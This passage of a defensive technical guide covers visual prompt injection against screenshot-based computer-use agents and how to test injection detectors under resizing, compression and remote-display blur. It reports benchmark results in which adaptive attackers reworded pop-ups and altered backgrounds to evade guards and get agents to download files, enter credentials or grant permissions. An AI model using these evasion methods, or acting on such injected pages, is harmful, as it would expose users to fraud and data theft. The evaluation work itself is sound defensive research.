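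Screenshot experiments support the reply for some transformations. WebInject worked despite known colour profiles and resizing, and WebMirage worked despite resizing and new page arrangements. The attacker loses some freedom. If averaging halves the screenshot's width and height, each group of four pixels has only one effective value. But adding 16 to all four pixels still raises their average by 16.

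None of these experiments optimised a perturbation through JPEG compression or a remote-desktop codec. Ran and Zhao acknowledge that their JPEG results don't establish robustness against an attacker who does so. Fixed compression may therefore hinder careless attackers, but developers shouldn't rely on it to stop those who know it is being used.

Resizing is even less reliable, because attackers already plan for it and the 2025 grounding attacks succeeded more often on smaller images. Compression also failed to remove letters hidden in textures, and it can erase pale text that a check needs to read. A developer who still wants to use compression should apply it to both the agent's and the guard's copies of the image.

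### Attackers who rewrite the page

Knowing the defence also helps attackers who use only visible content. For the AdaptiveVPI benchmark, the source of the innocuous-looking pop-ups in earlier sections, Zhang and colleagues combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three malicious goals to make 180 pages for agents that receive only screenshots and another 180 for agents that also receive page structure.

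A non-adaptive attacker left each page unchanged. An adaptive attacker had a written description of the defence but not its weights, and could test up to ten versions of each page, including the original. After each attempt, a language model used the defence's feedback to revise the pop-up's wording and choose among a few background settings. The researchers then ran the selected version three more times, for 540 runs per defence and type of agent.

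They measured three levels of harm:

- Diversion means that the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
- Compromise means that it requests the malicious file, types into the fake sign-in form or grants the permission.

The agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B. Compromise rates were as follows, with "fixed" for the original pages and "adapted" for the revised ones:

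| Defence | Screenshot only, fixed | Screenshot only, adapted | With page structure, fixed | With page structure, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested | 89.3% | not tested |
| WARD-0.8B | 92.0% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD-2B | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| Image-embedding classifier | 92.0% | 96.9% | 89.3% | 95.6% |
| LLaVA, prompted | 92.0% | 95.9% | 89.3% | 95.9% |
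| Text-embedding classifier | not applicable | not applicable | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| DeAction, with Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Warning from VPI-Bench | 96.5% | 99.1% | 89.4% | 96.7% |
| Warning from a pop-up study | 98.7% | 99.3% | 91.9% | 94.8% |
| Warning from WASP | 97.2% | 98.7% | 93.7% | 97.4% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

After adaptation, the compromise rate averaged 91.87% across the ten defences for screenshot-only agents and 91.99% across the eleven for agents with page structure. Adaptation mattered less for most defences than these averages suggest, because most barely worked against the fixed pages, where compromise already averaged 78.2% and 81.4%. Adaptation may also have made the pop-ups more persuasive, not just harder to detect. The image classifier had raised no alarms on the fixed pages, so there was nothing to evade,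 yet compromise still rose by about 5 points.

Adaptation mattered most for the few defences that had worked. On the fixed pages, SnapGuard's alarms on plain landing pages kept the screenshot-only agent's engagement at zero, although diversion was 76.7%. The only compromises were file downloads, which need one click and no second page. After adaptation, diversion rose to 90.8% and engagement to 83.3%. The attacker could replace the plain background of the sign-in or permission page with a screenshot of the original website, which probably added enough edges to raise φ above SnapGuard's threshold.

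The other partial successes depended on the attacker's goal, so a defence that limits one kind of harm may not limit others. After attackers adapted, DeAction limited the compromise rate to 43.3% on permission pages for agents with page structure. For screenshot-only agents, the worked examples limited it to 46.7% on sign-in pages, because they showed the agent refusing to enter credentials.

The wording also made a large difference before any adaptation. On pop-ups from VPI-Bench, which state the malicious request openly, SnapGuard, DeAction and both versions of WARD cut compromise to zero for agents with page structure. On the fixed AdaptiveVPI pages, the same four defences allowed compromise rates between 15.9% and 88.7%. A high detection rate on explicit instructions is therefore weak evidence that a defence will catch requests that look routine.

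Successful pages usually worked on other models too, unlike most of the targeted pixel perturbations. Pages that had compromised Qwen in at least two of three runs compromised screenshot-only agents in an average of 92.2% of runs with Gemma-4-12B and 83.9% with Muse-Glimmer-30B. An attacker could develop a page on one small model and use it against another without testing it on the second model first. Zhang and colleagues didn't test these pages on the large commercial models that resisted most visible injections in the tests described earlier.

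An attacker could make more than ten attempts, so these rates are not upper limits. But compromise doesn't always mean confirmed damage, because typing any text into the fake sign-in form counts, even if it isn't a real password. The benchmark excludes pixel-level perturbations and doesn't test blurred, compressed or shrunken screenshots, so it can't show whether degradation would help the attacker or the defence.

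### A link's destination is not in the picture

The button's address doesn't appear in screenshots of the AdaptiveVPI pages, so a genuine page and a malicious one could look identical. A check that uses only the screenshot would then flag both at the same rate, making its detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate, however good its vision model is.

When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages, the compromise rate fell to zero for both screenshot-only agents and agents with page structure. But the retrained model also flagged harmless versions of the pop-ups 38.9% of the time for screenshot-only agents and 76.7% of the time for agents with page structure, up from 1.1% for each. The harmless versions were worded differently from the attacks, which gave the model some visible differences to learn from. An attacker could remove those differences by copying a legitimate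 notice word for word.

A developer can avoid this limit by having the browser report a link's address before the agent clicks. That information may be unavailable when the agent works through a remote-desktop window. The next screenshot may show the new site's address bar, but if the click starts a download, the file may arrive before the next check runs.

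## Test coverage needed before relying on a visual check

Researchers have tested agents under several common kinds of image degradation but visual checks under only two. The table sorts the tests from earlier sections by what they varied. A dash means none of them covered the condition.

| Condition | Tests of agents and grounding models | Tests of visual checks |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Zhao, Chen and Wang; Ran and Zhao; Han and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
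| Blur | Zhao, Chen and Wang; Ran and Zhao; Han and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | — |
| Resizing | Zhao, Chen and Wang; Sun and colleagues | Zhao, Ji and colleagues |
| JPEG compression | Ran and Zhao; Han and colleagues | — |
| Remote-display codec | — | — |
| Stale frames | — | — |
| Several conditions at once | Wu and colleagues (blur with greyscale) | — |
| Adaptive attacker, clean images | Zhang and colleagues (warnings and examples in the prompt) | Zhang and colleagues |
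| Adaptive attacker, degraded images | — | Zhao, Ji and colleagues (resizing only, one round) |

Even the table cells that have results for visual checks cover little. Du and colleagues reported only F1 under noise, and ScaleGuard checks only for text that appears when a picture shrinks. Zhao, Ji and colleagues tried JPEG compression and blur only as defences, so they didn't measure how either affects a detector.

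Developers have also done little to test their guards against adaptive attacks. According to Zhang and colleagues, WebAgentGuard's developers tried one fixed instruction aimed at the guard, and DeAction's developers didn't consider attacks tailored to it. WARD's developers trained it against adaptive attacks, but only ones that changed text.

Published results therefore can't tell a developer whether a check will work on a particular system's images. The following seven steps would test that.

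### Step 1: List the images the system can produce

Saved images are a better basis for the list of image conditions to test than configuration settings, because some image changes happen without the developer choosing them. Anthropic advises developers to log a screenshot at every step so that they can investigate failures. Developers can also use these logs to find out which image sizes, file types and compression levels reach the agent and the check. The logs contain any private data that was on the screen, so the developer has to protect them.

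Some conditions appear only late in a task. To save money, Anthropic suggests keeping the 3 most recent screenshots and removing older ones in batches of 25, so a request can contain up to 28. Because the stricter size limit described earlier applies above 20 images, screenshot size could change repeatedly during a long task.

#### Choosing combinations

Suppose the list has four scales, four JPEG quality levels, three resampling kernels, three remote-display settings, two colour formats and two page themes. Testing every combination would take 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 576 versions of each page.

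Pairwise testing uses far fewer. It requires every pair of settings, such as a scale of 0.5 and a dark theme, to appear together in at least one case. The scales and JPEG levels alone form 16 pairs, so the plan needs at least 16 cases. These 16 are enough:

| Case | Scale | JPEG quality | Kernel | Remote frame | Colour | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 90 | Area | None | 4:4:4 | Light |
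| 2 | 0.75 | 75 | Bicubic | Coarse | 4:2:0 | Dark |
| 3 | 0.75 | 50 | Lanczos | None | 4:2:0 | Light |
| 4 | 0.75 | 25 | Area | Finished | 4:4:4 | Dark |
| 5 | 0.67 | 90 | Bicubic | Finished | 4:2:0 | Light |
| 6 | 0.67 | 75 | Area | Coarse | 4:4:4 | Dark |
| 7 | 0.67 | 50 | Bicubic | Coarse | 4:4:4 | Light |
| 8 | 0.67 | 25 | Lanczos | None | 4:2:0 | Dark |
| 9 | 0.50 | 90 | Lanczos | Coarse | 4:4:4 | Dark |
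| 10 | 0.50 | 75 | Lanczos | None | 4:2:0 | Light |
| 11 | 0.50 | 50 | Area | Finished | 4:2:0 | Dark |
| 12 | 0.50 | 25 | Bicubic | Finished | 4:4:4 | Light |
| 13 | 0.38 | 90 | Area | None | 4:2:0 | Dark |
| 14 | 0.38 | 75 | Lanczos | Finished | 4:4:4 | Light |
| 15 | 0.38 | 50 | Bicubic | None | 4:4:4 | Dark |
| 16 | 0.38 | 25 | Area | Coarse | 4:2:0 | Light |

"None" means the software captures the screen locally. "Coarse" means it captures a remote frame before the picture has sharpened, and "finished" means it does so afterwards.

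Pairwise testing suits ordinary software because many bugs depend on only one or two settings. It can miss failures that require three settings together, and these may be common with images because the damage accumulates. Suppose a line of text is 20 brightness levels darker than its background, and the check needs at least 5 levels of difference to read it. If shrinking, JPEG compression and a coarse remote frame each preserve 60% of the contrast, any two of them leave 7.2 levels, but all three leave 4.3, which is too little for the check to read the text.

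Scale, JPEG quality and remote frame have 48 possible combinations, and the 16 cases include only a third of them. Covering every combination of any three settings from the full list would take at least 48 cases. Adding the combinations that the deployment produces most often, plus the harshest ones, would improve coverage with fewer cases. Case 16 has the harshest scale, compression and remote frame, but only with a light theme, so a dark version would be a sensible 17th case.

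When a case fails, the developer can find the cause by restoring one setting at a time to its clean value. But the share of cases that fail isn't an estimate of how often the check will fail in use, because the plan gives rare and common settings roughly equal weight.

### Step 2: Run the same pages clean and degraded

A developer can save lossless screenshots from a set of tasks, make degraded copies and run the check on both. Because both sets show the same pages, differences between pages can't explain a change in the results. Zhang and colleagues used a similar shortcut to test detectors and action guards. They recorded agents running without a defence, replayed the recordings through each check, and stopped each replay at the first alarm.

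Replaying recorded runs with degraded screenshots takes little compute and can measure the check's verdicts on those images. Measuring harm requires new agent runs, because the recorded agent chose its actions from clean screenshots. With a smaller image, it might have missed a pop-up or clicked somewhere else.

The developer also needs to know which injected instructions the agent can still read in the degraded images. Before testing agents, Wu and colleagues had people attempt a sample of the noisy tasks to confirm that they were still possible. To test a visual check, the developer can similarly ask the agent's model to transcribe each degraded page. The most important attacks are those the agent can read but the check misses. The results should still include attacks the agent can't read, as a separate group, because a different agent might be able to read them.

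#### Testing whether a difference could be chance

McNemar's test compares two results for each page and uses only the pages whose result changed. Let b be the number of attacks that the check caught on the clean page and missed on the degraded one, and c the number that changed the other way. If degradation had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is

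p = 2 · Σ_{k=0}^{m} C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, or 1 if the formula gives more,

where n = b + c, m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pages from n.

Suppose a check catches 160 of 200 attacks on clean pages and 150 when the same pages are degraded. If ten attacks changed from caught to missed and none changed from missed to caught, p is 0.002, which is strong evidence that degradation harms the check. If 40 changed from caught to missed and 30 from missed to caught, the totals are the same but p is about 0.28, so the drop could easily be chance. However, the verdict changed on 70 of the 200 pages, so the check's verdicts on individual pages are unstable.

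Published totals can hide such changes. When Zhao, Ji and colleagues randomly masked parts of their attack pictures, 68 of 100 attacks succeeded, the same number as without masking. But only 94.1% of the originally successful attacks still worked, which implies that masking stopped four attacks and made four others succeed.

The test also needs enough changed pages. If all the changes go in the same direction, p is 0.063 with five changed pages and 0.031 with six. Under the stricter scoring rule in the same study, ScaleGuard's effect on adapted attacks came from only four changed pages. All four favoured the detector, but p was still 0.125, the lowest possible value with four changes. A high p-value from a small test doesn't show that degradation is harmless.

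### Step 3: Increase severity until the check fails

Passing a test at one setting doesn't show how close a check is to failing. A developer could shrink full-size screenshots in steps from 0.9 to 0.3 of their width and find where detection drops below the required level. If the deployed system uses a scale of 0.67, a check that first fails at 0.65 has almost no margin, while one that first fails at 0.4 has room for a change in screen size or provider limits.

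Sun and colleagues tested agents while varying the resolution, the number of marks on the screen and how often accidental clicks or minimised windows interrupted the task. Success fell gradually as the disturbance grew. A check with a fixed cut-off may fail more suddenly, because a small change in the image can push many similar pages past the cut-off at once.

A check may also get worse and then recover as severity increases, or fail only within a narrow range. Text hidden in a texture is more legible in a very small copy than in a medium one, and slightly lightening pale letters can move them past SnapGuard's cut-off of 240. The sweep should therefore include intermediate settings and every image size the system uses.

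The attack's position on the page also matters, because moving an injected line by a few pixels changes how its letters align with the downscaled image's pixel grid and with JPEG's 8×8 blocks. Sun and colleagues varied the position of subtitles when testing agents, and tests of a visual check could vary the position of injected text in the same way.

### Step 4: Keep the thresholds frozen

The developer should choose the check's threshold on clean pages and leave it unchanged in every degraded test. Choosing the best threshold for each condition would overstate the deployed check's performance, because that check has only one threshold.

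If detection drops at a frozen threshold, degradation may have shifted the scores of malicious and harmless pages together, so that the threshold is in the wrong place, or it may have made the two groups harder to tell apart. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) helps distinguish these causes. It is the probability that a random malicious page gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

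If detection falls but AUC stays the same, a new threshold may fix the problem. If AUC falls too, the check has probably lost information it needs. Du and colleagues report an AUC of 0.742 for SnapGuard and 0.652 for an image-embedding classifier on their main test set, but they report no AUC for their noise test.

Setting a threshold also requires more pages than some studies have used. Zhao, Ji and colleagues allowed false alarms on at most 5% of 30 clean pictures, or one picture. One false alarm in 30 is still compatible with a true rate of about 15%.

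A developer who changes the threshold or retrains the check after a failure needs to test it again on new pages, because fixing one failure can cause another that goes unnoticed. When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD on their attack pages, its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from VPI-Bench rose from zero to 45.6% for screenshot-only agents and 42.1% for agents with page structure.

### Step 5: Report detection and false alarms separately

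The results for each condition should include the number of attacks caught, the number of harmless pages flagged, and the size of each group, because F1 alone can hide a change in either rate.

#### How many pages the test needs

If a check raises no false alarms on n independent harmless pages, the highest true false-alarm rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

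If a check raises no false alarms on n clean pictures, the 95% upper bound on its true false-alarm rate is close to 3/n for moderately large n. Zhao, Ji and colleagues saw no false alarms from ScaleGuard on 70 clean pictures, which gives an upper bound of 4.2%. Their adaptation test also had no false alarms, but it used only 40 clean pictures, so the upper bound is 7.2%.

The same calculation applies to missed attacks. To show that a check misses fewer than 1% of attacks, the developer needs 299 independent attacks without a miss. If the check misses one, the requirement rises to 473 attacks. Showing a miss rate below 10% takes only 29 attacks without a miss.

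Repeated runs on the same page are not independent. In the AdaptiveVPI tests of screenshot-only agents, the detectors raised no false alarms in 60 harmless runs. If each run had used an independent page, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate would be 4.9%. But the tests ran 20 pages three times each. If repeated runs always gave the same verdict, the limit would be 13.9%. The 20 pages also came from only ten websites, so they may be less informative than 20 unrelated pages.

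To show a miss rate below 1% in each of the 16 cases above, a developer needs 4,784 test images, although the same 299 attacks can be reused in every case. Each of the 16 claims would also have its own 5% chance of error. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the developer would need 574 attacks per case, or 9,184 test images. A developer with a smaller budget could test a few common conditions thoroughly and check the others only for large failures.

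#### How often an alarm is real

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. If q is the share of pages that contain an attack, D the detection rate and A the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = D·q / (D·q + A·(1 − q)).

On clean images, SnapGuard had an average detection rate of 66% and an average false-alarm rate of 9%. If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, 1,000 pages would produce an average of 0.66 real alarms and about 90 false ones, so about 0.7% of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.066%. Showing that the rate is that low would require testing about 4,500 harmless pages without an alarm.

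False alarms also accumulate over a task. At SnapGuard's false-alarm rate of 0.14 on screenshots, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent screens is

1 − 0.86²⁰ ≈ 95%.

A system that blocks flagged pages would stop nearly every harmless task of that length. Interrupting no more than 5% of them would require a false-alarm rate below about 0.26% per screen. Errors within a task may cluster, so a developer should also run whole harmless tasks and measure how many are interrupted.

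The share of pages with attacks, q, varies between systems. An agent that reads email from strangers will probably encounter more attacks than one that works in a company's accounting program. If a developer doesn't know q, calculating the result for several plausible values is safer than using the share in the test set.

### Step 6: Repeat adaptive attacks in each condition

An attack adapted to clean images may not be the strongest against degraded ones. If the system captures the screen right after each click, an attacker could show a pop-up at that moment, while the image from a remote screen is still coarse. If the guard receives a smaller image than the agent, the attacker could choose text that only the agent can read. A test that only degrades finished attack pages doesn't let the attacker exploit these weaknesses.

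A full test of each defence could take up to 37,440 runs. It would repeat the search by Zhang and colleagues in 16 conditions on their 180 screenshot-only pages, with up to ten attempts and three final runs per page in each condition. With their limit of 12 steps per run, the test could take up to about 449,000 agent steps.

A practical compromise is to run the full search on clean images and in the two or three conditions where the check performed worst. The developer can then test the pages from that search in the other conditions. Those results would give a low estimate of the risk, because the attacker hasn't adapted the pages to those conditions.

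The sample-size calculations above don't cover an attacker who can keep trying. If a check misses 1% of attacks and the attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure should have a higher chance of success.

### Step 7: Measure harm at the end of the task

The check's verdicts don't show whether it prevented harm, because it might flag a page after the agent has downloaded a file, or catch an attack that the agent would have ignored. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a compromise only if it happened before the first alarm. They used fake credentials and harmless files, and determined the outcomes from page addresses, the agent's actions and the test server's logs.

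Each condition also needs runs without the check, since some attacks may fail only because the agent can't read them. The developer can then calculate what share of the attacks that succeed without the check still succeed with it.

Some outcomes have no simple log entry, so researchers use a language model as a judge, which also needs testing. In the pilot study by Wu and colleagues, the judge agreed with people on 94.44% of task outcomes and 97.22% of safety verdicts. These percentages match 34 and 35 out of 36 runs. If the pilot had only 36 runs, the judge's true error rate on safety could still be about 12%.

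A high agreement rate is also easier to reach when most runs are safe, because a judge that calls every run safe will usually be right. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was still high for the safety verdicts, at 0.84. When testing a visual check, it would help to have people review every run the judge marks as unsafe and a random sample of the others.

### What to do with untested images

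A deployed system will sometimes produce images that the tests didn't cover, for example when the monitor changes or the connection is poor. The developer should decide in advance what the agent may do in those cases. Three measures can reduce the risk, though each has a drawback.

#### Give the check the agent's image

The simplest way to prevent a mismatch is to give the agent and the check the same image at the same size. If an attacker could alter the agent's screenshot, the check should take its own screenshot and apply the same resizing and compression. The developer also has to confirm that the model provider doesn't shrink one copy further.

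This can rule out a cheap guard, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in the earlier example with a 4K monitor. The developer could use a more expensive guard, or shrink the agent's image to match the guard's and accept less accurate clicks. The developer could also send the guard full-resolution tiles, but this requires more model calls and causes more false alarms.

Matching images doesn't guarantee that both models can read them equally well. The agent may still recognise blurred text that a weaker guard misses.

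#### Measure the image, then wait, stop or ask

Before the check runs, the software can compare each image's size, file type and compression level with the tested range. Blur is harder to measure because a blurred page and a plain page both have few sharp edges. On a remote desktop, the developer could display a small strip of known text in several sizes, with a running clock beside it. If the check can't read the smallest text that the tests covered, or the clock is behind, the software treats the image as untested.

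The strip takes up screen space, and the developer needs permission to run software on the remote machine. It can also give false reassurance, because a remote-display codec may show the strip sharply while a new dialog elsewhere on the screen is still blurred.

When an image is outside the range, the software can wait and capture the screen again, because blur from a remote connection often clears. The tool in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) follows a similar rule. If the frame is stale, it sends no clicks or keystrokes and returns a new screenshot, which the agent uses to plan its next actions. Waiting slows every affected step, and it doesn't help if the image is permanently too small.

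Stopping the task is safer but can prevent the agent from finishing most tasks. If 10% of images fall outside the tested range and each one ends the task, only 12% of 20-step tasks will finish, assuming one image per step and that the images are independent. A less disruptive rule would let the agent scroll and wait, but not type, download or submit anything until it gets an image within the tested range.

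Asking a person lets the task continue. Anthropic calls confirmation of irreversible actions the most effective protection against prompt injection, however well the classifiers perform. But people may stop reading the requests if they get too many. At a false-alarm rate of 0.14 per screen, a harmless 20-screen task would produce 2.8 requests on average. Each request should state the action and the link's address in text, because a blurred screenshot may be no clearer to the person than to the check.

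#### Use page structure as a second source

Image degradation doesn't affect page structure, which can also supply link addresses missing from a screenshot. *Tactile* (2026) notes that screen images also usually don't show whether a control is enabled, selected or focused. If an instruction appears in the page structure but the check can't find it in the screenshot, the software can treat the image as untested.

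According to *A11y-Compressor* (2026), an accessibility tree written out as a flat list doesn't clearly separate an open dialog from the page behind it. Comparing the tree with the screenshot could therefore raise false alarms over text that the dialog covers. The website's owner also controls the markup behind the tree, so an attacker may be able to write misleading labels.

This measure would also help most in remote-desktop windows, but it is often unavailable there because they provide no page structure. The agent then has to rely on better images or human confirmation.

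### What Anthropic asks of developers

Anthropic's May 2026 guide mostly lists safeguards for developers to add. Besides human confirmation and logging, it recommends limiting the agent's permissions and treating all web content as untrusted. An agent that can't send email, for example, can't leak data that way even if every check fails. These safeguards depend less on image quality than a visual check does, so they are worth having whatever the test results.

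The guide's advice on testing images is about clicks. It recommends overlaying predicted clicks on the original screenshots to diagnose errors, and its tests of image size and resizing methods measure click accuracy. The seven steps above would extend this testing to detection.

Anthropic says its researchers continuously attack its defences and that it takes part in outside evaluations. The guide describes the classifiers as free and adding almost no delay, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. A developer who relies on the classifiers would need to measure their effect on images from the deployed system. Because the classifiers steer Claude instead of blocking pages, the agent's actions may be the only result the developer can score.

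This protection also depends on how a developer connects the agent. In May 2026, the classifiers ran automatically with Anthropic's official computer-use tool but not with tools developers defined themselves. A test on the official tool would therefore overstate the protection of a product that uses its own screenshot and click functions.
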